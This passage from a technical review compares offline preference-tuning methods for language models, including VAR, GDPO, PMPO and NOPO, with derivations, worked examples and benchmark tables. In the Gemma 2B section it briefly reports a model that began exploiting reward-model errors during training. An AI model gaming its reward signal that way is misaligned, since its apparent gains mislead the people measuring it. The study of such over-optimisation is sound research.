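Only one of these responses, $y_i$, answers prompt $x_i$, and the rest answer other prompts. If all of them had been sampled from the reference model given $x_i$, a plain average of $e^{r/\beta}$ would estimate $Z$ correctly, without the factor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The factor would make sense if the batch were a uniform sample of all possible texts, as Du and colleagues assume for large batches, but eight answers to eight different prompts are far from a uniform sample.

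The consequences are serious. Suppose the batch has two prompts and $\beta = 1$. For the first prompt, its own answer has a log-probability of −60 and a reward of 1, while the other prompt's answer has a log-probability of −100 and a reward of 0. The two terms in the sum are $e^{-59}$ and $e^{-100}$, so the second is negligible. The first answer's weight is then

$$\frac{e^{1}}{\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-59}} = 2e^{60}$$

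If its reward were 3 instead of 1, the numerator and the estimate would both grow by a factor of $e^2$, so the reward would cancel out and the weight would still be $2e^{60}$. If the training code follows the published formula, VAR mostly weights answers by how improbable they are under the reference model. A longer answer with a log-probability of −150 would have $e^{90}$ times the weight of the first answer, whatever its quality.

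Du and colleagues also found that the variance of the estimate fell sharply as the batch grew from two to eight, but an estimate with low variance can still be inaccurate. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks was 67.5% with batches of two, 68.3% with four and 68.4% with eight. It was 68.3% when they estimated $Z$ from separate responses that the reference model had generated for each prompt.

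They take the similar scores as support for the estimate that needs less computation, but the scores are equally consistent with the weights having little effect. In this experiment, each prompt had only its highest-rated response, so the weights could only change the relative importance of prompts. Plain SFT on the same responses would have shown how much the weighting adds, but the benchmark table doesn't include it.

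Normalisation is easier for methods that use several responses per prompt. NCA, for example, normalises the weights over responses to the same prompt. *Reward Alignment Optimization*, by Li, Leng and colleagues, proposes another offline method that trains towards exact target probabilities, and handles normalisation through a principle called "prefix consistency".

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

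The main experiments compared VAR with DPO on ten Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues trained on OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 examples that corrects common biases in reward models, such as a preference for long answers. They tested on 8,200 prompts from Anthropic-HH. They did not use Anthropic-HH's training examples because the reward models often scored the rejected response above the preferred one.

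The table gives average rewards on the test prompts for six of the models. The first two columns of results are for training that started from the pretrained model, and the last two are for training that started from an SFT model.

| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
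| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 4-bit | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR scored higher than DPO on all ten models when training started from the pretrained model, and on nine of ten after SFT. The abstract reports an average gain over DPO of 7.16%, without showing the calculation. Averaging the differences across all ten models gives 7.0 points from the pretrained models and 5.7 points after SFT. Much of this gain comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4-bit precision, which DPO left with a lower reward than no tuning. Excluding that model, the average gain after SFT is 3.9 points.

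The same reward model supplied VAR's training signal and scored the test responses, which favours VAR. It was also still biased towards longer answers. In one example, about finding the size of a car's fuel tank, it gave a rambling DPO answer 60.8 and a short, accurate VAR answer 31.7. This bias would have favoured DPO on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT, where DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's.

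As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred answers. Among models trained from the released chat versions of Llama, VAR had a higher average win rate than DPO at all three sizes, with 62% against 29% at 1 billion parameters, 74% against 66% at 3 billion, and 71% against 49% at 8 billion. DPO did better on harmlessness at 3 billion parameters, with 76% against 63%.

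These differences may be partly due to a learning rate that was too high for DPO. Du and colleagues used rates of 0.000005 and 0.00001 for both methods, five to ten times the rate at which DPO worked well in Çağatan and Akgün's tests on a small model. DPO's validation reward was volatile and tended to decline from early in training, while VAR's rose gradually. This supports the claim that VAR tolerates high learning rates, but is weaker evidence of which method is better when each has suitable settings.

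Results on other tasks varied. After training on UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.4% on four benchmarks with VAR, 57.4% with DPO and 61.8% with no tuning. However, both methods lowered its GSM8K score from 86% to about 74%. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%, compared with 8.3% for VAR.

### Speed compared with on-policy training

Du and colleagues also compared VAR with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an on-policy method that generates several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. On Qwen2.5-3B, one pass through the data took 42 minutes with VAR and 2 hours 54 minutes with GRPO, making VAR about four times as fast. On Llama 3.2 3B, VAR was about five times as fast, taking 37 minutes compared with 3 hours 8 minutes for GRPO.

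VAR and GRPO were similar in quality. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO had an average reward of 68.2 and VAR 67.3. On Llama 3.2 3B, VAR scored 61.5 and GRPO 60.3, though GRPO needed SFT first to train stably. GRPO was probably poorly tuned on Llama, since SFT followed by DPO reached 69.0 on the same model.

The timings also seem to exclude the reward calculations VAR does before training. It calculates and saves a reward for every combination of prompt and response in each batch, so a batch of eight requires eight calculations per example. Even with those rewards ready, VAR was slower on Llama 3.2 3B than DPO, which took 32 minutes, and plain SFT, which took 28.

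### Large weights and missing responses

The weights grow exponentially with reward, so a few examples can dominate. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on slightly outdated samples, describes a standard measure of this problem, the effective sample size. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

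For the 100 responses above, the effective sample size with exact weights is 57 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 20, because almost all the weight is on the 20 copies of C. Real prompts have far more possible responses, and the best may be much rarer. Clipping the largest weights would raise the effective sample size but bias the result. Du and colleagues reject clipping because it blurs the distinction between responses with similar rewards.

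VAR also needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, and the exponential weighting magnifies the reward model's errors. At $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 148. PPO and GRPO also depend on a reward model, but they can use it to score new outputs as the policy changes.

VAR cannot learn from a response that is missing from its data, however high its reward would be. Ten samples from the reference model include no C about 11% of the time, and exact weights would then lead the policy to give A a probability of about 38% and B about 62%. The derivation also assumes that the training data come from the reference model, but these experiments used ready-made datasets. If A, B and C appeared equally often in the data, correct weights would give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67% instead of their posterior probabilities.

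Sampling from the current policy would help with missing responses, but forward KL requires an average over responses drawn from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) works around this by sampling a group of responses from the policy, defining a target over that group alone, and training the policy to match it. It adds the mismatch to GRPO's loss as a squared error, which is numerically more stable than forward KL.

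### GDPO and generative flow networks

Another approach avoids estimating $Z$ by checking the policy one token at a time. It uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build an object in steps so that each finished object's probability is proportional to a positive score.

The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes. In the example, let each score be the reference probability times $e^{r}$, which is 0.50 for A, 0.82 for B and 1.48 for C, for a total flow of 2.79. Suppose B and C start with the same token, so a flow of 2.29 passes through it. The policy should choose that token with probability 2.29/2.79 = 0.82 and then continue to C with probability 1.48/2.29 = 0.64. C's overall probability is then 0.53, the same as in the posterior.

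Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, apply this idea to offline preference data without a separate reward model. Let $F(s)$ be the flow through an unfinished text $s$, $R(s)$ the score for stopping there, and $\top$ the token that ends a response. Two conditions must hold:

$$F(s)\,\pi(\top \mid s) = R(s), \qquad F(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s) = F(s')$$

where $s'$ is $s$ with one more token. The first condition gives $F(s) = R(s)/\pi(\top \mid s)$. Substituting this into the second leaves an equation with only the policy and the scores, and GDPO's loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of its two sides, summed over the response. $Z$ never appears.

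GDPO's score combines the reference model's probabilities with a term for whether the annotator preferred the response. The printed formula takes the logarithm of zero for every rejected response, so the training code presumably substitutes a finite number. The formula also uses the reference probability of only the latest token, not the whole text. GDPO's target therefore differs from RLHF's posterior and is probably flatter, which may account for some of the variety in GDPO's outputs.

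Kwon and colleagues tuned OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the meaning of several responses to the same prompt. The table shows the results on Anthropic-HH at three sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures make token choices more random. Lengths are for a temperature of 1.0.

| Method | Diversity at 0.6 | Diversity at 0.8 | Diversity at 1.0 | Average length in tokens |
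|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 75 |
| ORPO | 38.2 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 80 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 176 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 248 |
| GDPO | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 69 |

GDPO had the highest diversity at every temperature, but it was only 2 to 3 points ahead of SFT at the two lower temperatures. Much of GDPO's advantage over DPO may therefore come from keeping variety that the SFT model already had.

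GDPO's win rate at a temperature of 1.0 was 43.7%, with a standard error of 9 points, compared with 51.8% for DPO. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether GDPO's answers were worse. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.5 increased its diversity to only 50.8 and cut its win rate to 20.6%, so a higher temperature was a poor substitute for GDPO. However, the diversity measure does not account for quality, so irrelevant or incoherent answers can also count as diverse if they are far apart in meaning. GDPO did poorly on summarisation, and Kwon and colleagues attribute this to consistency being more important in that task.

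Later work has applied GFlowNets mainly to reasoning, with on-policy training. *FlowRL* (2025) trains models to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward, so that they keep several ways of solving a problem. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the extra network that such methods use to estimate $Z$, and it outperformed the tested alternatives in maths and coding. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with it reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, within 25 points of OpenAI's older o3-mini.

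*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes MARA, a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning that gives the target distribution several peaks without requiring a GFlowNet.

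## PMPO, which can learn from good or bad examples alone

VAR gives every response a positive weight, so if a prompt's only recorded response is bad, the model learns to imitate it. But some feedback consists mostly of failures. For example, every program a model writes may fail its tests, or a safety reviewer may flag harmful answers without supplying better ones.

*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO), which accepts any mixture of good and bad responses, including only one kind. KTO also takes unpaired labels, but PMPO derives its loss from a posterior, and the derivation shows how strong the KL term must be when all the examples are bad.

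### Success as a yes-or-no event

Let $S$ be the event that a response succeeds, and $p(S \mid y,x)$ the probability of success for response $y$. PMPO aims to maximise the policy's overall chance of success. For any distribution $q$ over responses, the logarithm of that chance splits into two parts:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[p(S \mid y,x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,p(S \mid y,x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\pi(\cdot \mid S,x)\big)$$

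Here $p_\pi(y \mid S,x)$ is the policy's distribution over responses given that the response succeeded. The KL term is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the quantity of interest. Expectation–maximisation (EM) raises this bound by alternating between two steps:

- The E-step keeps the policy at the reference model and chooses the $q$ that makes the KL term zero. By Bayes' rule, this is the posterior, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(S \mid y,x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the reference model's chance of success.
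- The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and adjusts the policy to raise the bound. Only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the policy, so this means maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is SFT on responses from the posterior.

The new policy can then serve as the reference model for another round. Suppose A, B and C succeed with probabilities of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, as in the Bayesian reading of RLHF. One round of EM raises the overall chance of success from 38% to 66%, and a second raises it to 87%. After the second round, the policy produces C 80% of the time. After $n$ rounds, the policy equals RLHF's optimum with $\beta = 1/n$. Repeated rounds therefore make the policy collapse onto C, just as maximising reward with no KL penalty would.

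PMPO extends MPO, which *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced for controlling simulated bodies. MPO assumes success and infers which actions most probably led to it, rather than looking for the actions that maximise reward. A second network estimates the total future reward, $Q$, of each action. The E-step weights sampled actions by $e^{Q/\eta}$, choosing $\eta$ so that the weighted distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the current policy. The M-step fits the policy to the weighted actions, again limiting the KL divergence. MPO often learned about ten times as fast as the best existing methods, with almost the same settings for every task.

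MPO's weights are always positive, like VAR's. With yes-or-no labels, a failure has a weight of zero, so it has no effect on training.

### Success as the absence of failure

To make use of failures, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite the posterior. Let $S'$ be the event of failure, so that $p(S \mid y,x) = 1 - p(S' \mid y,x)$. Substituting this into the M-step objective and multiplying by $Z$ gives

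$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[p(S' \mid y,x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The second lowers the probability of failures. Let $Z'$ be the reference model's chance of failure, and $\mathcal{D}_r$ the distribution of its failed responses. Dividing by $Z'$ and dropping the constant leaves

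$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{Z'}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

For a single prompt, this objective has the same optimum as SFT on the posterior, but it needs only bad examples and a reference model. Its KL term follows from the derivation, whereas RLHF adds one as a penalty, and the two KL terms run in opposite directions.

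The exact weight on the KL term, $1/Z'$, differs between prompts and is usually unknown, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a single setting, $\beta$. In PMPO, $\beta$ weights a KL penalty, as in RLHF, but it must also be large enough to offset the push away from bad responses.

### The running example with only A rejected

Suppose annotators reject A and accept B and C. The reference model gives these responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the posterior is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and $Z' = 0.5$. With only A in the training data, the objective is, up to a constant,

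$$-\log \pi_A + \beta\,(0.5\log \pi_A + 0.3\log \pi_B + 0.2\log \pi_C)$$

Lowering $\log \pi_A$ by 1 adds 1 to the objective through the first term and subtracts $0.5\beta$ through the second. At $\beta = 2$ the two cancel, and only the terms in B and C remain. Their sum is highest when A has no probability and B and C share it in the ratio 3:2, which is exactly the posterior. The policy reaches it without any good examples, because the KL term determines how the probability taken from A is divided between B and C.

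At $\beta = 4$ the penalty is stronger than the derivation requires, and the optimum is about (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), so A remains fairly common. When $\beta$ is below 2, the objective has no upper limit, because lowering A's probability always adds more to the objective than the penalty subtracts. In a table of three numbers this would do little harm if $\beta$ were above zero, since A would approach zero and B and C would keep their ratio. In a neural network, however, all responses share parameters, and continually lowering the probability of one can damage the others.

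The rarer failures are, the larger $\beta$ must be. If annotators rejected only C, $Z'$ would be 0.2 and $\beta$ would have to be at least 5. For a fault that appears in 1% of responses, it would have to be at least 100. In their conference poster, Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the condition for learning from bad examples alone as $\beta \ge 1$, but this is sufficient only when every response fails. In that case, the two terms cancel at $\beta = 1$ and the policy learns nothing.

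Long texts add another difficulty, because a particular rejected answer may have a probability of only $e^{-60}$ under the reference model, and even an exact KL term then barely penalises the policy for making that answer impossible. On a small fixed dataset, no practical $\beta$ would give the objective a finite optimum. Stable training then depends on a supply of new responses, a limited number of passes over the data, and the policy generalising from each bad answer to others like it.

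### Combining good and bad examples

The full objective adds SFT on the accepted responses, $\mathcal{D}_a$:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PMPO}} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_a}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The setting $\alpha$ divides the weight between good and bad examples. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest 0.5 when both kinds of label are equally reliable, and a higher or lower value when one kind is more reliable. PMPO averages over good and bad examples separately, so it doesn't need equal numbers of each.

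The table gives the optimum for several settings in the running example, where the accepted examples are B and C in the reference model's proportions.

| Examples used | α | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad only | 0 | 1 | no finite optimum | | |
| Bad only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bad only | 0 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | no finite optimum | | |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
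| Good only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Good only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

With good examples alone, the KL term is unnecessary and only mixes the reference model back in. With both good and bad examples, $\beta$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)/Z'$, which is 1 here. Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.5 when using both, which is below this minimum.

They also compare PMPO with IPO. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both losses push preferred responses up and rejected ones down in the same way, apart from a constant factor, but they limit this push with different penalties. If the compared responses come from the reference model, IPO penalises the variance of the log-ratio, while PMPO penalises the mean of the negative log-ratio. This affects stability because IPO's penalty grows with the square of the gap and always outweighs the push eventually, whereas PMPO's push and penalty both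 grow at a constant rate, so the penalty never outweighs the push if $\beta$ is too small.

### Test functions and simulated bodies

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three versions of PMPO, trained on good examples, bad examples or both. They first tested these on three standard mathematical functions whose lowest value is zero. At each step the policy proposed four points, and the two with the better values counted as good. All three versions reached the optimum. DPO, using the best and worst of the four points, performed about as well as the version trained on both kinds of example.

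The next tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, in which a policy controls simulated bodies, for example to make a humanoid stand, walk or run. A learned $Q$-function ranked four proposed actions in each state, and again the top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad. PMPO matched or beat MPO on these tasks, even when it learned only from bad actions. DPO worked well when the policy chose from a fixed list of actions. When the policy chose from a continuous range, DPO needed a $\beta$ of 20 and learned slowly.

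The effect of $\beta$ matched the derivation fairly closely. Across values from 0 to 2, training on good actions alone was insensitive to $\beta$. Training on bad actions alone required $\beta$ above 1, and with no KL term the policy could quickly collapse. Training on both could work over a wider range of values, but generally needed $\beta$ above 0.5 for the best results. Since half the actions were always bad, the exact weight for bad actions alone would be about 2, which is the value Abdolmaleki and colleagues used elsewhere.

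### Robot stacking

In these tests the policy could keep trying new actions, but a further experiment used a fixed dataset. It had at most one labelled action per state, so there were no pairs to compare. A simulated robot arm had to stack coloured blocks using camera images. The data came from 140,000 attempts recorded during an earlier reinforcement learning run. A value function trained on all of these attempts labelled each action in the first 40,000 as better or worse than expected.

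The baseline was a policy trained on all 140,000 attempts with behaviour cloning (BC), the robotics equivalent of SFT. BC also served as the KL term, because imitating everything in the data keeps the policy close to the mixture of policies that produced it.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| BC on everything | 24 |
| Good actions and BC | 26 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Bad actions and BC | 77 |
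| Good actions, bad actions and BC | 93 |

BC alone did poorly because it copied many bad attempts. Giving the good actions more weight hardly helped, since the labelled portion contained few of them. Lowering the probability of the bad actions more than tripled the reward, and using all three signals gave the best result.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong and that the effect may be weaker in more natural settings. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of labelling all 140,000 attempts with the value function and imitating only the good actions, which might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that bad examples can be very valuable when good labels are scarce, but not that they are generally worth more than good ones.

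### Tuning Gemma 2B

In the language experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. At each of about 4,000 steps, the policy generated four responses to each of 128 prompts. A reward model trained on human comparisons ranked each set of four, and the top two counted as good. This is on-policy training with a reward model, unlike standard DPO. The DPO baseline used the best and worst of the four responses.

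All three versions of PMPO raised the reward. Training on both good and bad examples raised it faster than training on either alone, and was competitive with DPO. Training on bad examples alone again worked only when $\beta$ was large enough. GPT-4 also compared the tuned models' responses to unseen prompts with the original Gemma's, and generally preferred PMPO's.

Partway through training, however, the version that used both kinds of example began to exploit errors in the reward model, and its win rate against the original model fell. This version had learned fastest and was the first to over-optimise. The KL term may have offered little protection, because Abdolmaleki and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the policy. The term then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. The EM example shows that repeated rounds are equivalent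 to steadily weakening the penalty in RLHF.

### Estimating the KL term

According to Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the main limitation is that learning from bad examples requires a good estimate of the KL term. It is preferable to calculate the term exactly, because otherwise estimating it well takes many samples from the reference model.

In the running example, suppose the only sample from the reference model is the rejected response A, and training also uses that sample to estimate the KL term. The objective becomes $-\log \pi_A + \beta \log \pi_A$. At $\beta = 2$, this equals $\log \pi_A$, so training makes the rejected response more likely. An exact KL term avoids this because it includes B and C, even though neither is in the data.

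For a language model, an exact KL divergence over whole texts is out of reach. PMPO instead takes a response $\tilde y$ from the reference model and goes through it token by token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde y_{<i})\big)$$

At each position, the calculation compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token that appears in $\tilde y$. Only the choice of $\tilde y$ is random, and the estimate is correct on average. This requires full access to both models' token probabilities. These were not available in the robot experiment, so the unlabelled attempts supplied the many samples needed.

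Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position also takes a lot of computation. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes an estimator for the reverse KL divergence that reduces this by calculating the terms for the most probable tokens exactly and sampling from the rest. PMPO's KL term uses the opposite direction, so it would need its own version of the estimator.

### Learning from wrong answers in reasoning

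Maths and coding supply many bad examples because a program can check each answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 maths problems using either only the policy's correct answers or only its incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

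| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

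Training on incorrect answers alone came close to PPO and GRPO on a single attempt and preserved the untrained model's success over many attempts. Training on correct answers alone made the policy repeat a narrow set of solutions. The AIME results over 256 attempts are less certain, because the test has only 30 problems and the best and worst results differ by only four.

Zhu and colleagues' loss lowers the probability of wrong answers, whereas PMPO lowers the logarithm of that probability. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, their loss stays finite without a KL term, and its effect on a wrong answer weakens as that answer becomes rare. In the running example, a small step would change the scores behind the probabilities of A, B and C in the proportions −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. B therefore gains on C as well as on A, though nothing in the data favours B over C, while PMPO at $\beta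 = 2$ ends with B and C in their original ratio.

Bad labels can also be more reliable than good ones. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. When Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs by Qwen3-4B that had passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on one benchmark and 65% on another. Their method, NOPO, therefore trains only on the failures, with the loss

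$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

In NOPO, $\beta$ sets how sharply the push fades as the response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, reducing A's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the push to 18% of its initial strength.

Xu and colleagues point out that failures show what to avoid but not which responses should become more likely instead. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss for each prompt by the share of its 16 sampled responses that passed. If none passed, the prompt has no effect, which matches the exact PMPO objective when every response fails.

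After training with NOPO, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts on five coding, logic and maths benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. The gain depends on allowing many attempts. On the competition problems in CodeContests, training with GRPO led to 37% solved at the first attempt, compared with 27% for NOPO, but with 512 attempts NOPO reached 67% and GRPO 49%. NOPO suits tasks where a program can check many candidate answers, and is less suitable for a chatbot that gives one answer.

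These results favour using both good and bad examples when the good labels are trustworthy, as PMPO does with an intermediate $\alpha$. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly found that good samples sharpen correct reasoning, bad samples encourage exploration, and training needs both.

### Dreamer 4 and other later uses

One prominent use of PMPO is in Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that plays the video game Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what the game would show after each action. The policy learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the model's simulation of the game without playing the real one.

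During that practice, PMPO used only the sign of each action's advantage, which shows whether the outcome was better or worse than a value network had predicted. Ignoring the advantage's size weights tasks equally even when their rewards differ in scale. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.3, and used a frozen copy of the imitating policy as the reference model.

They also reversed the KL term, averaging over the policy's actions to keep the policy more firmly within reasonable behaviour. This gives up the guarantee in PMPO's derivation. In the running example, the reversed term levels off at about 0.69 as A's probability approaches zero, so on fixed data no value of $\beta$ would stop training from pushing that probability down. But Dreamer 4 keeps sampling new actions from the current policy, so a rare action is seldom sampled and pushed down again. Hafner and colleagues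 report that the balance between the three terms needed little tuning.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. The task takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate players made the pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the simulation improved on imitation at every milestone, especially the hardest. However, the agent comparisons did not test PMPO against another reinforcement learning objective.

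Robotics researchers continue to develop the two-step approach. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) reweights sampled actions, then fits a generative robot policy to them. The supervised loss used for fitting keeps the policy close to earlier demonstrations so that it retains what it learned in pretraining. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the name PMPO, but for an unrelated variant of GRPO.

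## Learning a target distribution directly from comparisons

VAR and PMPO train towards a posterior built from the reference model, so the reference model's habits stay in the target. In the running example, A keeps a probability of 0.18 partly because the reference model produces it half the time. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025), which also appeared under the title *Beyond RLHF*, take the reference model out of the target. They assume that an ideal language model exists and that people's choices reveal its output probabilities:

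$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma} + \pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}(y_2 \mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\gamma \log \pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}$ as the reward. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in probability affects people's choices. It is unrelated to SimPO's margin, which uses the same letter.

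With $\gamma = 1$, reward gaps of 1 and 2 mean that the ideal model produces B 2.7 times and C 7.4 times as often as A. The target probabilities for A, B and C are therefore 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which match the target given by the entropy bonus behind SimPO, not the posterior. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same choices imply a more concentrated target of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already studied this assumption with $\gamma = 1$. They show that if people choose this way, DPO's optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{ideal}}^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ scales the log-ratios. In the example, this is again the posterior when $\beta = 1$. But people might instead judge how much better a response is than its fluency under the reference model would suggest.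 Their choices would then depend on the log-ratio, and DPO would recover the ideal model exactly.

Both accounts predict that people prefer C to A 88% of the time, so comparisons alone cannot show which target is right. Leaving out the reference model is an assumption about how people choose. (Outside language models, *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates distributions that represent human beliefs from similar data.)

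### Three objectives for one target

Yun and colleagues derive three ways to train towards the ideal model. In practice, each adds a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, which makes the target depend partly on the reference model again.

| Objective | Closest existing method | Reward model | Samples from the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | DPO | no | only for the KL penalty |
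| Preference distillation | REBEL | yes | optional, but used in the experiments |
| Reverse KL | RLHF | yes | yes |

**Preference maximum likelihood (PMLE)** puts the policy in the place of the ideal model and maximises the probability of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMLE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

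The first term of PMLE's loss is DPO's loss without the reference probabilities. It is also SimPO's loss without length normalisation or a margin, which Çağatan and Akgün derived from an entropy bonus. The main addition is the explicit KL penalty, without which PMLE has DPO's problem with unanimous labels.

**Preference distillation** replaces each label with a probability. A reward model $\hat r$ first learns from the comparisons, and the policy then learns to predict the same chance of winning for each pair:

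$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p \log p_\theta + (1-\hat p)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

where $\hat p = \sigma(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2))$ and $p_\theta$ is the policy's prediction under the assumed preference model.

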